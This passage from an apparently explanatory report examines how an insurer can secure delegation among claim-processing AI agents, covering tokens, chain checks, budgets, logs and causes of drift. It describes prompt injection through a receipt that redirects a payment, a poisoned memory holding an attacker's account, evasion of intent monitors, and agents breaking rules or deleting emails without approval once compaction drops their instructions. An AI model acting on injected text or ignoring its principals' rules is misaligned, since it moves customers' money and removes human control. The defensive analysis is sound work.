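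Dalugoda argues that removing a record also makes verification fail. This is true of a record in the middle of the chain, because every later signature depends on it, but not of the last record. If the payment agent's record were missing from the end, the orchestrator's record would still form a valid, shorter chain. The insurer could cover this case by having the gateway refuse a payment unless the last record names the agent requesting it.

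In version 0.1, the issuer's key signs every record, including the ones that agents add. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the issuer's key recorded the payment agent's step, not that the payment agent took it. If the insurer gave the agents the issuer's key, any of them could forge a grant from the claims manager. If it instead kept the key in a separate signing service, the agents would need to contact that service at every step, and only the checking would work offline. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in version 0.2.

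HDP records the scope but does not enforce it. It checks the signatures, expiry, session and maximum number of records, but leaves the receiving system to decide whether a payment fits the permission. A token that allowed payments of up to €500 would pass these checks even if it came with a request for €5,000.

There is less evidence on HDP's performance than on AIP's. Dalugoda reports that a chain of ten records takes under 2 milliseconds to verify and is about 4 to 8 kilobytes in size, but describes no test behind either figure and no experiment with attacks. The security argument relies on the known strength of the signature method. Dalugoda works for Helixar, the company that publishes the HDP software, and nobody independent has yet confirmed the results for either protocol.

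### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Central server | Revocation | Offline checking | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared login | Depends on the login system | Also locks out the person | Depends on the login system | Common, but unsuitable for a chain |
| OAuth token exchange | Needed for each new token | Depends on how the organisation sets it up | Possible if the tokens are signed | IETF standard since 2020 |
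| Macaroons | Not needed to narrow a token | Expiry, or a list that the checker keeps | Yes, with the issuer's secret key | Published in 2014 and well studied |
| Biscuit | Not needed to narrow a token | Expiry, or a list that the checker keeps | Yes, with the issuer's public key | Libraries in several languages |
| AIP | Not needed to narrow a token | Expiry, preferably within an hour | Yes, once the checker has the public key | Prototype from 2026, untested in production |
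| HDP | Not needed to check a token | Expiry and the end of the session | Yes, with the public key and session identifier | Version 0.1 from 2026 |

Checking tokens offline makes quick revocation difficult, because a gateway with no connection to other systems can't detect that the claims manager has withdrawn a grant. If a thief copied a token at noon and it expired at 18:00, the thief could use it for six hours, even if the manager had revoked it. AIP reduces this risk by recommending tokens that last less than an hour, but the insurer would then have to issue at least ten during its ten-hour day, and the system that issues them would effectively become a central service.

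Token exchange is the most sensible choice for this insurer. A server can easily handle an exchange for each of 180 payments a day. It also gives the insurer one place to enforce the planned topology and to stop issuing tokens when something goes wrong. But no agent can obtain a new token while the server is down, so the insurer needs a manual procedure for outages.

Biscuit would suit an insurer whose orchestrator starts many short-lived sub-agents that can't reach the server, or whose partners want to check a delegation chain themselves. An organisation could also combine the two approaches, with a server issuing the first token and the agents narrowing it afterwards. HDP is easier to justify as an additional record than as the main control, because something else would have to enforce the limits.

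Whichever format the insurer chooses, the token only helps if the receiving system requires it. Prakash cites a scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting language models to tools, which found that none required authentication. A payment gateway that accepted requests without a token could not enforce any of the limits in the written grant.

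### What a token cannot limit

A token limits what an agent may do, but not its reasons for doing it. In the earlier example, a traveller hid a sentence in a receipt and the orchestrator ordered a payment of €480 to someone else's account. With token exchange, the token would name the claims manager as the subject and the payment agent as the actor, and the request would reach the gateway before 18:00 with permission to send payments. With AIP, the amount would be below the limit, the delegation depth would be correct, and the delegation would include a reason, perhaps "pay claim 4071". All the signatures would be valid.

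Prakash acknowledges that AIP can't prevent the harmful use of permitted tools. Dalugoda describes a case that HDP can't detect, in which a legitimate agent follows an injected instruction and adds a genuine record with a misleading summary. The reason in an AIP token and the statement of intent in an HDP token may help an investigator later, but both are only text, and a program can't easily tell whether they are true.

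The insurer can build part of a payment's purpose into the token by making each grant more specific. Instead of allowing any payment of up to €500, a token could allow one payment of €480, on claim 4071, to the account in that traveller's policy record. The injected instruction would then fail because the account was wrong. But if the orchestrator copied the account number from the receipt into the token, the token would authorise the fraudulent payment. The written grant therefore bars agents from changing bank details, and ordinary software should take the number from the policy record.

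Narrower tokens don't help when the claim itself contains false information. If a traveller lied about a suitcase being delayed, the payment would go to the right person's account for a claim the orchestrator had honestly approved.

If the manager approved all 180 payments herself over ten hours, she would receive a request about every three minutes. South warns that people who face many such requests start to approve them by reflex. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, a method related to OAuth, sends a request to the person's phone or another device while the agent continues with other work. The insurer could reserve it for payments to a new account or claims close to the €500 limit, and rely on the limits in the token for the rest.

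## Checking the chain while agents run and after an incident

A valid signature on the payment agent's token shows who issued it, but not whether every earlier step stayed within the claims manager's grant, so the insurer has to check the whole delegation chain before each payment. It also needs records that let it repeat the check weeks later if a payment turns out to be wrong.

### Five checks on every action

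| Check | What the insurer would refuse |
|---|---|
| Every link has a valid grant | A token from an unknown issuer, or one that depends on a grant the manager has withdrawn |
| Each scope lies within the one before | A limit of €1,000 for the payment agent when the orchestrator's is €500 |
| No grant outlasts the one before | A payment token valid until 20:00 under a grant that ends at 18:00 |
| The chain is no deeper than its limit | A request from a helper that the payment agent started |
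| The action lies within the last scope | A payment of €650, or an attempt by the payment agent to open a medical certificate |

Let S₀ to Sₙ be the scopes along the chain and e₀ to eₙ their expiry times. An action a at time t then has to satisfy

a ∈ Sₙ ⊆ … ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀ and t ≤ eₙ ≤ … ≤ e₁ ≤ e₀

and n, the number of delegations after the manager's grant, must not exceed the maximum depth. For the insurer, that maximum is 1.

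With token exchange, the authorization server can make the first four checks when it issues the payment agent's token, and the gateway then compares the payment with that token. Repeating the server's checks at the gateway is safer. In *PCM* (2026), a protocol for signed messages between agents, the recipient rechecks every scope against its parent, so it rejects a grant that is too wide even if faulty signing software has approved it. The insurer's gateway would need access to the server's grant records to do this, because the token lists the earlier agents but not their limits.

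A grant can also become invalid during the day. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a verifier that checks each token for revocation, from the last to the first, without relying on the result of any earlier check. If the manager withdrew the orchestrator's grant at noon, the gateway would refuse a payment at 12:01, even though the payment agent's own token did not expire until 18:00.

Comparing each grant only with the one directly above it can let a later grant restore access that an earlier one removed. *NostrAgent* (2026), a design for agent identity and delegation, works this way and treats an empty list of resources as "unrestricted". But an empty list is a subset of every other list. If the manager's grant named the day's claim files and the orchestrator passed on a grant with an empty list, that grant would pass the check, and the next one down could name every file the insurer holds. *NostrAgent*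 includes the empty list for operators' convenience and acknowledges that using it loses earlier restrictions. The insurer can avoid the problem by comparing each action with every scope in the chain, as PCM does.

The grant also has to match the request. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) describes a prototype in which four participants handle a reimbursement. Before acting, each receiving agent checks that the sender is the caller named in the evidence, that the delegation was meant for this recipient, and that the attached authorization is the one the evidence refers to. If any check fails, the agent does not act on the request or forward it, even if each document is valid by itself. Similarly, the insurer's gateway could refuse a valid grant for claim 4071 that arrived with a valid request about claim 4072.

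### Comparing actual delegations with the planned topology

A chain can pass all five checks and still include a delegation that nobody planned. To find such a delegation, the insurer can draw a graph from the authorization server's records, with a point for each agent and an arrow for each grant, and compare it with the approved map. AG-MS.3 in the Cloud Security Alliance's draft calls for this comparison.

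The server can also enforce the map in advance. In AgentCap, each delegation needs a rule that names the type of agent passing on authority, the type receiving it and the maximum depth. The insurer would need only two rules, one letting the orchestrator delegate to document-reading agents and one letting it delegate to payment agents. The server would refuse any other grant, such as one from the document-reading agent to the payment agent. NostrAgent checks that the recipient of each grant is the issuer of the next, which prevents someone from splicing in a grant from another chain, and that the chain does not loop back on itself.

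A missing arrow can also indicate a problem. If the gateway recorded a payment but the server recorded no delegation from the orchestrator for that claim, the payment agent may have acted alone, or someone else may have used its credential.

A graph of grants doesn't show delegation that happens without a grant. The agents that attacked Hugging Face assigned each other work through messages, so a graph of their grants would have had no arrows. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for collecting evidence about agents, uses separate software to record both formal delegations and messages between agents. The insurer could add those messages to its graph and look for pairs of agents that exchange work without a grant.

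### Sixty valid tokens worth €30,000

A rule about types of agent doesn't limit how many agents of each type the orchestrator may start. Suppose it starts 60 payment agents, one per claim, and gives each a token for a single payment of up to €500. Every token is narrower than the orchestrator's own grant and passes all five checks. Every arrow in the graph runs from the orchestrator to a payment agent, as planned. Yet together the tokens allow €30,000 in payments, more than the daily limit of €20,000.

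*Global Coherence* (2026) describes this problem more generally. Agents that each track only their own spending cannot protect a shared budget, and adding checks between them doesn't help, because none of them can see the total.

One remedy is to divide the budget in advance. Splitting €20,000 equally among 60 agents would give each €333, so none could pay a claim of €480. The orchestrator could instead issue only 40 tokens of €500 each. But if the first 40 claims averaged €111, the agents would spend €4,440, and the other 20 claims would wait while the remaining €15,560 was tied up in those tokens.

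The other remedy is a shared counter, which suits the insurer better because all its payments pass through one gateway. The gateway adds up the day's payments and refuses any that would take the total above €20,000. It must check and update the total in one indivisible step, which *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) also requires for budgets that several agents share. If the total stood at €19,600 and two requests for €300 arrived together, a gateway that checked both before adding either would approve both, bringing the total to €20,200.

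*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) reports a simulation of this failure with agents making purchases. Separate checks approved every purchase, but the agents exceeded the overall tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a shared budget, they never exceeded it. The size of the excess depends on the simulation's setup, so it doesn't predict what an insurer would lose. The shared budget left about half of the tolerance unused because it reserved a cautious estimate for each purchase, roughly twice the average exposure. The insurer wouldn't need that margin, since it knows the amount of every payment.

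Other totals besides money are worth tracking. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the surrounding software also enforces session-wide limits on irreversible effects and computing costs, which the agents cannot negotiate. The insurer could likewise cap the number of payment agents running at once. Sixty running together on an ordinary day might be the first sign of a problem with the orchestrator.

### Sub-agents at another company

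The insurer can make these checks because it runs the whole chain. Suppose it hired an outside company to read receipts, and that company's agent passed handwritten ones to an agent at a specialist firm. The insurer would have a contract with the company but not with the specialist firm.

Tomašev and colleagues describe this as a chain from A to B to C in which A can monitor B but may be unable to monitor C directly. B may not want to reveal its supplier to its client, and the three may use different monitoring systems. They propose that B monitor C and send A a signed summary of C's performance, and that A monitor how well B monitors C. In their example, the summary states that C completed a sub-task with a quality score of 0.87 and used five hours of processor time.

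The signature proves that B wrote the summary, but not that C's work was good or that B checked it carefully. Under the same proposal, B is liable to A for C's failures, which gives B a reason to check C's work beforehand but also to play down any failure afterwards. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that A has to trust B's ability to verify, and suggest that an independent body certify B's monitoring. That moves some of the trust to the certifier, and B's behaviour may change after certification. Tomašev and colleagues haven't tested the scheme.

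The insurer can rely less on B where it can judge the result directly. It has the original receipts, so staff could compare a random sample with the dates and amounts returned. This would reveal misreading by either firm, but not whether the specialist had kept copies of medical certificates or passed them to a fourth company. To guard against this, the insurer would need a contractual right to inspect the specialist's records, or a rule that B may not pass the documents on.

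### SentinelAgent's seven properties

Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, combines many of these checks in a single service for US federal agencies. Ordinary software, rather than a language model, signs every token and inspects agents' calls to other systems and the results. It enforces seven properties:

| Property | Requirement | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Authority narrowing | No agent passes on more than it received | Deterministic |
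| Policy preservation | The security rules on the original request apply at every step | Deterministic |
| Reconstruction | An investigator can trace any action back to a person | Deterministic |
| Containment | Agents can do only a limited amount after the service detects a violation | Deterministic |
| Permitted calls | Agents make only the calls on an approved list | Deterministic |
| Permitted outputs | Agents return only approved types of output | Deterministic |
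| Intent preservation | Each sub-task still serves the original request | Probabilistic |

If the insurer's document-reading agent tried to send a claim file to an outside address, the service would block the call because it isn't on the agent's list. The agent is allowed to open the file, but if it returned a profile of the traveller's background instead of dates and amounts, the service would block the output.

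Patil tested the service on 516 scenarios he wrote himself, 150 attacks and 366 harmless requests. It stopped every attack and blocked nothing harmless. But he also designed the defence, and he built each category of attack so that the check on calls, outputs or intent could catch it. The list of permitted calls stopped 130 attacks, and the list of permitted outputs stopped the other 20. The score therefore shows that the software applied its lists correctly, but not what share of real attacks would violate them. Patil calls the result "a property of the current benchmark" and says that a benchmark by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

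The benchmark's test of outputs is also easier than the real task, because each output carries a tag with its type and the service compares that tag with the approved list. It doesn't examine the content of outputs with a permitted tag, so a biased decision tagged as an ordinary eligibility result would pass.

Intent remains hard to check. Patil's service looks for suspicious words and then uses a small language model to judge whether the sub-task contradicts the original request. Without special training, that model recognised 1.7% of malicious requests. After training on 190 examples from government work, it recognised 88.3% in cross-validation, where Patil tested it on examples he had held back. The benchmark results list the same figure, but it probably comes from the cross-validation, because no whole number of attacks out of 150 gives 88.3%. When he reworded attacks to sound harmless,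 the intent check alone caught only 3 of 23.

Some requests don't contain enough information for any such check. One of Patil's examples is a request for a statistical summary of patterns in denied claims. An insurer could word this request the same way whether it wanted to find unfair refusals or to refuse more people.

The receipt with a hidden instruction exploits this weakness. If the orchestrator orders a payment of €480 to the wrong account and describes it as "pay claim 4071", the call is permitted, the bank's confirmation is a normal output, and the description is harmless. Patil acknowledges that an attack with these three features would succeed. The insurer is still better protected if ordinary software takes the account number from the policy record.

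Patil also used a program to check the six deterministic properties across about 2.7 million states of a formal model of the service, and it found no violations. This is good evidence for the design, but a programming error could still cause the actual service to violate those properties. The service is also a single point of trust, because anyone who controlled it could sign any grant. Patil suggests running three copies and requiring two of them to sign each grant, which he has tried only in simulation.

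### Proving who delegated the work

After an incident involving two companies, investigators need to know which one released the harmful output and whether the other requested the work. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) propose separate evidence for each question.

The software that runs an agent calculates a hash of everything the agent releases and signs the hash with a key the agent can't access. If someone later changed an amount in the receipt company's report from €80 to €480, the hash would no longer match. But if the agent itself had written €480 because of a hidden instruction, the signature would still be valid and would show only where the error came from.

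For delegations, Liu and Yu compare three kinds of record:

- In a signed list, each agent's record contains a hash of the record before it, and the company that runs the agent signs the new record.
- In a Merkle chain, each record contains one hash calculated from all the records so far. This can also let someone verify a single earlier record without the rest.
- In a co-signed graph, both companies sign the same description of any delegation between them.

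All three reveal a missing, inserted or altered record as long as the signing keys stay secret. Liu and Yu tested their software on 27,000 manipulated records and it accepted none, although this mainly tests whether they programmed the rules correctly.

The designs differ in how they handle a stolen key. A thief with the receipt company's key could invent a report and a record stating that the insurer's orchestrator had commissioned it. If the orchestrator's real record is visible, the thief can calculate the necessary hash from it. Only the co-signed graph would reject the forgery, because the signed list and the Merkle chain don't require the insurer's signature.

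Co-signing fails if the thief has both keys or the two companies collude. It also doesn't stop a company from rewriting the part of a chain that lies entirely within its own systems, so it would add little protection for the insurer's three in-house agents. It doesn't prevent an agent from creating too many sub-agents either, since each of 60 delegations could carry both signatures. Liu and Yu propose limiting the number with a signed maximum and a counter, much like the one for the daily limit.

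The insurer would also have to be online to sign each delegation, and the delegation would fail if it didn't respond. The delay is small when everything works. Checking the records took about 0.02 milliseconds for the signed list and 0.5 for the co-signed graph. In a test with a real language model and 30 tasks per design, tasks averaged 813 milliseconds with co-signing and 771 with no evidence. The simpler signed list averaged 826, so part of the difference is probably chance. These services all ran on one machine, and a connection between two companies would be slower.

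### Who should keep the logs

An agent's own account is a poor basis for an investigation. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with logs of what they had done in 5,851 real programming sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model that saw only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. A summary is meant to leave things out, so these figures don't show that the agents were dishonest. The study also tried to measure false claims but drew no conclusion about them, because its automated judge was much more lenient than a human reader.

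Logs from the software around the agent are more complete, but an outsider still has to trust that software. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check independently. They then made one framework falsify its log in 28 runs, by leaving out a reply from the model or inventing a sentence. The framework protected its log with a hash chain, in which each entry depends on the one before. The chain passed verification every time, because it could only reveal changes made after the framework wrote the log.

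Logs can be incomplete even when nobody is being dishonest. In 19 of 28 runs in one set, a widely used framework called SWE-agent rejected some of the model's replies without recording the replies or the rejections. Dai and colleagues noticed only because they kept a second record outside the framework. By comparing the two records, they found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In a separate test, an AI model that read only the framework's log recognised about half of the altered logs.

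For the insurer, the payment gateway can keep the second record. The gateway has to process a payment for money to move, and the agents have no control over what it writes. The authorization server can keep a third, of the grants it issued. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through an invented case in which an auditor compares three such logs to check whether a person approved an agent's emails. Applied to payments, the comparison would work like this:

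| What the logs show | What the insurer can conclude |
|---|---|
| All three agree on the amount, account and claim, and the grant came before the payment | The payment was within its grant |
| The gateway recorded an agent's payment, and the server's complete log has no grant for it | The payment was unauthorised |
| The gateway recorded a payment, but the server's log for that hour is lost | Nobody can tell, and the lost log is a separate fault |
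| The gateway recorded a payment that the agent's log lacks | The agent's log is incomplete, or someone else used its credential |
| The agent's log contains a payment that the gateway never processed | The payment failed, or the entry is false |

A single unauthorised payment would disprove a claim that every payment had a grant, so to support the claim, the insurer would have to match every payment in the gateway's log to a grant. Zhao also distinguishes a grant from a mere confirmation. If the claims manager clicked "approve" in the orchestrator's chat window and only the orchestrator's software recorded the click, the auditor would have no independent evidence of her approval.

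The logs need enough detail for this comparison. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records that an agent queried a database, but not what it asked for or received. Similarly, if a gateway log recorded only the time and the payment agent's name, an investigator couldn't match the payment to a claim. HANSARD numbers its entries in sequence, so a deleted entry leaves a visible gap.

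The gateway has no record of anything that bypasses it. If a developer connected the payment agent directly to the bank during a test and forgot to remove the connection, those payments would appear in neither the gateway's log nor its running total. The insurer could find them by comparing the log with the bank's statement every day. An outside auditor would also want the statement, because the insurer runs both the gateway and the authorization server and could alter either log.

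## What makes agents drift and how much drift has been measured

The insurer's logs can show that its orchestrator now refers 4% of claims instead of 10%, but not why. The provider may have updated the language model, or the orchestrator may have lost an instruction, stored a misleading note, or begun to receive different claims. Researchers have measured drift from model updates and lost instructions fairly well, but there is much less evidence on the other two causes. The easiest figure to quote, a median of 73 interactions before an agent drifts, comes from a simulation.

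### A changed model behind the same name

The insurer's software sends each request to an outside provider and names the language model that should answer. Some names refer to one dated version, but others refer to whichever version is current, so the provider can replace the model without the insurer changing anything. The provider can also alter the hidden instructions and software around the model.

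In an early comparison in 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reported large changes on several tasks, according to Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). When they asked the same version the same question twice, the answers disagreed in only 2.8% and 7.0% of cases, so chance alone is unlikely to explain large changes.

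Those models are long out of date, but a later test of ChatGPT-5 found a large change in behaviour within two months. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a troubled user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each, on subjects such as conspiracy theories and delusions of grandeur. A second model graded every reply for helpful behaviour, such as contradicting a false claim, and harmful behaviour, such as flattery. They ran the test in early October 2025 and compared the results with those from an existing benchmark, which had used the same 14 openings in mid-August. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. In October, under the same model name, the ratio was roughly reversed.

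ChatGPT-4o scored about the same on both dates, so a difference in procedure probably didn't cause the reversal. The sample is small, though, and Kirgis and colleagues could not identify what OpenAI had changed. The updated model's name ended in "latest", so users could expect updates, though not one this large. The change was an improvement, but an insurer would still need to know about it, because a more cautious orchestrator might refer 60 claims a day to staff who normally review 20.

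It takes more than two tests to tell whether behaviour changed gradually or all at once. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) found three sudden changes by asking five chatbot configurations the same questions twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The chatbots scored 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5 and 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5, and stated their confidence each time.

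| Service | When | What changed | Sign visible to a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | From 27 September onwards | Confidence in scores of presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and comments on them became almost three times as long | A renamed menu option, and another that disappeared the next day |
| Claude Opus 5 | Five days between 15 and 21 September | Scores of zero rose to 8% in one setting and 14% in another, from 2.5% or less | None |
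| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days between 18 and 24 September | Comments became 16% longer and scores of zero twice as common | A later date when asked where its knowledge ended |

Gradual change was much smaller. For the four configurations other than Mistral, answers 25 days apart differed by 0.06 to 0.14 points more than answers one day apart. Two answers on the same day differed by about 0.3 to 0.4 points. In an earlier study that Vasilyev cites, Cen and colleagues queried twelve models almost daily before the 2024 US election and found both gradual drift and abrupt steps, some of which matched no known update.

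The changes in Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 were also temporary. Opus 5 returned to its usual answers on the day Anthropic released its successor. Someone who tested either model only on the first and last days of the month would have missed the change.

These studies tested chatbots, not agents, and Vasilyev used consumer websites, where the web search and hidden instructions may change as well as the model. The insurer can reduce the risk by specifying a dated version of the model, until the provider retires it. The insurer would still have to trust the provider that nothing else had changed.

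### Instructions lost in a summary

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, the context window, is roughly 100,000 to 750,000 English words for most of the models in the studies below. When the record of an agent's work approaches the limit, the software around the agent usually has a model summarise the record, discards the original and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, removes 90 to 99% of the text, and two runs may keep different details, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026).

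Suppose the claims manager writes to the orchestrator at 09:00, "Refer any receipt without a date." By the afternoon, the orchestrator has read hundreds of documents, and its software compacts the record into a summary of the claims paid and the claims still open. If the summary omits the manager's instruction, the orchestrator has no record of it.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models nine tasks each to measure how agents behave after such a loss. In each task, an early message set a rule, harmless work followed, and the agent then received a request it could only fulfil by breaking the rule. No model broke a rule with the full history in view, but after one compaction the models broke rules in 30% of the runs. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5 but zero for GLM-5.1. Violations of one rule, a ban on purchases above $100 much like the insurer's limit, rose by 43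 percentage points.

Chen has good evidence that agents break the rule because it is missing from the summary. In 81 runs with compaction, agents broke the rule in 40% of the 63 where the summary had dropped it and in none of the 18 where the summary had kept it. Chen also edited summaries by hand, and GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when he removed it and in none when he put it back.

Violations of company-specific rules rose most, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Training has already taught models to refuse many requests that would break general norms, so they need no reminder, but hardly any model has learned in training that an insurer wants to see undated receipts. A safety test that covers only general norms could therefore give the insurer false confidence.

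The 30% is not an estimate of how often deployed agents break rules. Chen forced the software to write very short summaries, and violations fell to 7% when he allowed 300 words. Every run also ended with a request to do something forbidden, whereas most of the insurer's receipts presumably have a date. But he found the same failure with memory components from widely used agent software, in small tests of 20 runs each. Violations reached 65% with LangGraph, 70% and 95% for two models with LangMem, and 100% with an AutoGen component that keeps only the latest messages.

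Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested an agent that could delete emails. The user asked it to suggest deletions and added, "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted no emails in any of the 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), close to Chen's 40%. The agreement may be partly luck, since the tasks and models differed.

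### How many instructions survive

The two best estimates of how often compaction removes instructions are far apart. Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long records and found that the compaction methods they tested kept only 17% on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that 81% survived, based on 269 instructions in 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. Salle's team used a language model to judge each summary. A second judge put survival at 75.5%, a small difference compared with the gap between the two studies.

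The higher figure is probably closer to what the insurer should expect from a current coding agent, because it comes from real work. The lower figure comes from Wang's team, who built many of their records by joining separate conversations on similar topics. Two of the methods they tested did not use a language model to write summaries and kept almost nothing. But when the team tested 126 real instructions from software projects, no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

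An average also hides differences between kinds of instruction. In the real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The insurer's rule about undated receipts is an instruction about how to work, so a summary is more likely to lose it than "Settle today's claims".

The losses grow as a session continues, because each summary draws on the one before. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. The first summary dropped an average of 0.9 rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7. But the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the lost rules cannot explain why they began. Similarly, if the insurer's orchestrator has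 lost an instruction and stopped following it, it may have stopped for some other reason.

Good task results after compaction don't prove that an agent has kept its instructions. For two models with very large context windows, Salle and colleagues found that compacting early or late made little difference to task scores. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), by contrast, agents succeeded after compaction only 57% of the time on tasks they had reliably solved before. One likely reason for the difference is that the agents in the first study kept their work in files and could reread it. The insurer's claims are also in files, so its orchestrator could keep settling them smoothly after losing the rule about undated receipts.

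If the insurer starts a new session every morning with the full instructions, this kind of drift would reset overnight. The referral rate might be 10% every morning and 4% every afternoon. The daily rate would then stay at about 7%, and nobody would see the pattern without comparing mornings with afternoons.

Keeping the rule out of the summarised text largely solves the problem. When Chen had the software reinsert the rule after every compaction, which added about 35 words, violations fell to zero. Rules in the system message, a block of standing instructions that some agent software never summarises, also survived. However, when Wang and colleagues had the user repeat the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The insurer should put the rule about receipts in the system message and leave the €500 limit to the payment gateway, which doesn't depend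 on the orchestrator's context.

Agents may also stop following instructions that are still in their context. Chen cites a 2026 study by Gamage, which found that agents increasingly ignore prohibitions as a conversation grows longer. Gamage attributes this to the model's attention being spread over more text. Chen found no such effect in GLM-5.1, but tested it with a record of only about 4,500 words. If Gamage is right, keeping the rule in context would not be enough in a session that lasts all day.

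### Stored memories

Many agents keep notes between sessions and retrieve the relevant ones for each new task. The insurer's orchestrator might store the note "This airline no longer issues boarding passes." It would then retrieve the note for every claim involving that airline. If the note is wrong, the orchestrator might stop referring claims it should refer, even though neither the model nor its instructions had changed.

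In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use "memory drift" for cases in which a malicious or misleading memory changes what an agent does. To find the responsible memory, they restore a copy of the agent's state from just before an action and let the agent continue with all its memories. Then they restore the same state, rewrite one memory to remove the suspect content, and compare the two runs. They record whether the agent's next action changed, whether an attack or a rule violation disappeared, and whether the agent now completed its task. Because an agent's behaviour varies by chance, they repeat each pair of runs and take the majority result.

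In one case, a flight-booking agent retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious but is harmless, while another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address. Only rewriting the memory with the address prevents the agent from leaking the customer's credentials. A filter that judged memories by their wording would have removed the harmless one instead.

Testing five memories this way takes five extra runs for every action, which is too slow for a deployed agent. Pan and colleagues therefore run the tests in advance and train a smaller model on the results to estimate each memory's risk before the agent acts.

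The method is better at detecting a single bad memory than a gradual build-up of accurate ones. If the orchestrator had stored 300 notes, each recording that a reviewer approved a claim for delayed luggage, the notes together might lead it to stop referring such claims. Rewriting any one note would change nothing, so testing one memory at a time would not identify any of them as a cause. *DriftGuard* therefore supports the claim that a memory can redirect an agent, but is weak evidence that agents drift simply because their memories accumulate.

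### Retraining, settings, tools and users

Organisations can also cause drift themselves. Many fine-tune a model, training it further on selected examples to adapt it to their own work. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. A larger share of harmful advice made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to seek extra resources for itself and to comply with harmful requests, behaviours unrelated to medicine.

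The other model, Qwen3.5-9B, can write out its reasoning before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, and changed only at 90%. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, its answers worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. If the insurer shortened the orchestrator's reasoning to save money, the referral rate might fall that day because of training done months earlier. But Kaplan caused the change deliberately, in two small models tested as chatbots, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a large commercial model.

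The format of a request can also matter. Kaplan describes an experiment by Dickson in which nine models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time. The rate doubled when they had to answer in a structured data format. Agents use such formats for tool calls, so a test in ordinary prose could understate how often an agent misbehaves at work.

The software around a model also affects its behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour in ChatGPT-4o through the API as through the chat website, although OpenAI's documentation presents the API as a way to evaluate the website's model. The order of the questions seems to matter as well. Vasilyev reshuffled the questions each day and attributes most of the extra difference between consecutive days (0.08 to 0.20 points) to the new order.

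A new tool or a different group of customers could plausibly shift an agent's behaviour, but none of these experiments tracks an agent through such a change. The insurer could partly fill this gap by giving the orchestrator the same old claims before and after adding a tool. If the decisions differ more than they do between two runs without the tool, the tool is probably the cause.

### Agents that influence one another

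Agents can pass errors to one another. The best evidence comes from another of Chen's experiments, in which one model wrote the summary and another acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from one by DeepSeek-V4. The acting model was the same both times, so the difference came from the summary. At the insurer, an orchestrator could cause similar violations by dropping a restriction from the task description it sends to a sub-agent.

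This experiment covers a single handover. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) describes a slower process, in which agents that work together for a long time start to favour certain other agents, duplicate work or disagree more often. Rath combines twelve measures, including the consistency of answers, the choice of tools and the rate of human intervention, into an index from 0 to 1. Each system's first 20 interactions serve as its baseline. The index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. Stable systems completed 87% of tasks successfully, compared with 51% for drifting ones.

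Rath obtained these numbers from 847 simulated workflows. He states this clearly, but he also gives p-values and describes his results as validating drift as a reliability concern, so a hurried reader could mistake them for measurements of deployed agents. The designer's assumptions determine how fast a simulated agent drifts. The p-values show only that the difference is too large to attribute to chance within the simulation.

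If each claim involved two exchanges between agents, the insurer's orchestrator would reach 73 exchanges after 37 claims, less than two hours into its working day. An insurer that believed the figure might unnecessarily restart its agents every morning at ten. Rath's list of measures is more useful than his results, because the insurer can calculate many of the measures from its own records.

### How strong the evidence is for each cause

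| Cause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The provider changes the model or the software around it | Demonstrated in working services, though in chatbots rather than agents |
| A summary drops instructions | Demonstrated in real coding sessions |
| The agent then breaks the lost rule | Demonstrated in laboratory tests, some with widely used agent software |
| Fine-tuning or a new reasoning setting changes behaviour | Demonstrated in the laboratory, with small models |
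| A false or malicious memory redirects the agent | Studied in constructed cases |
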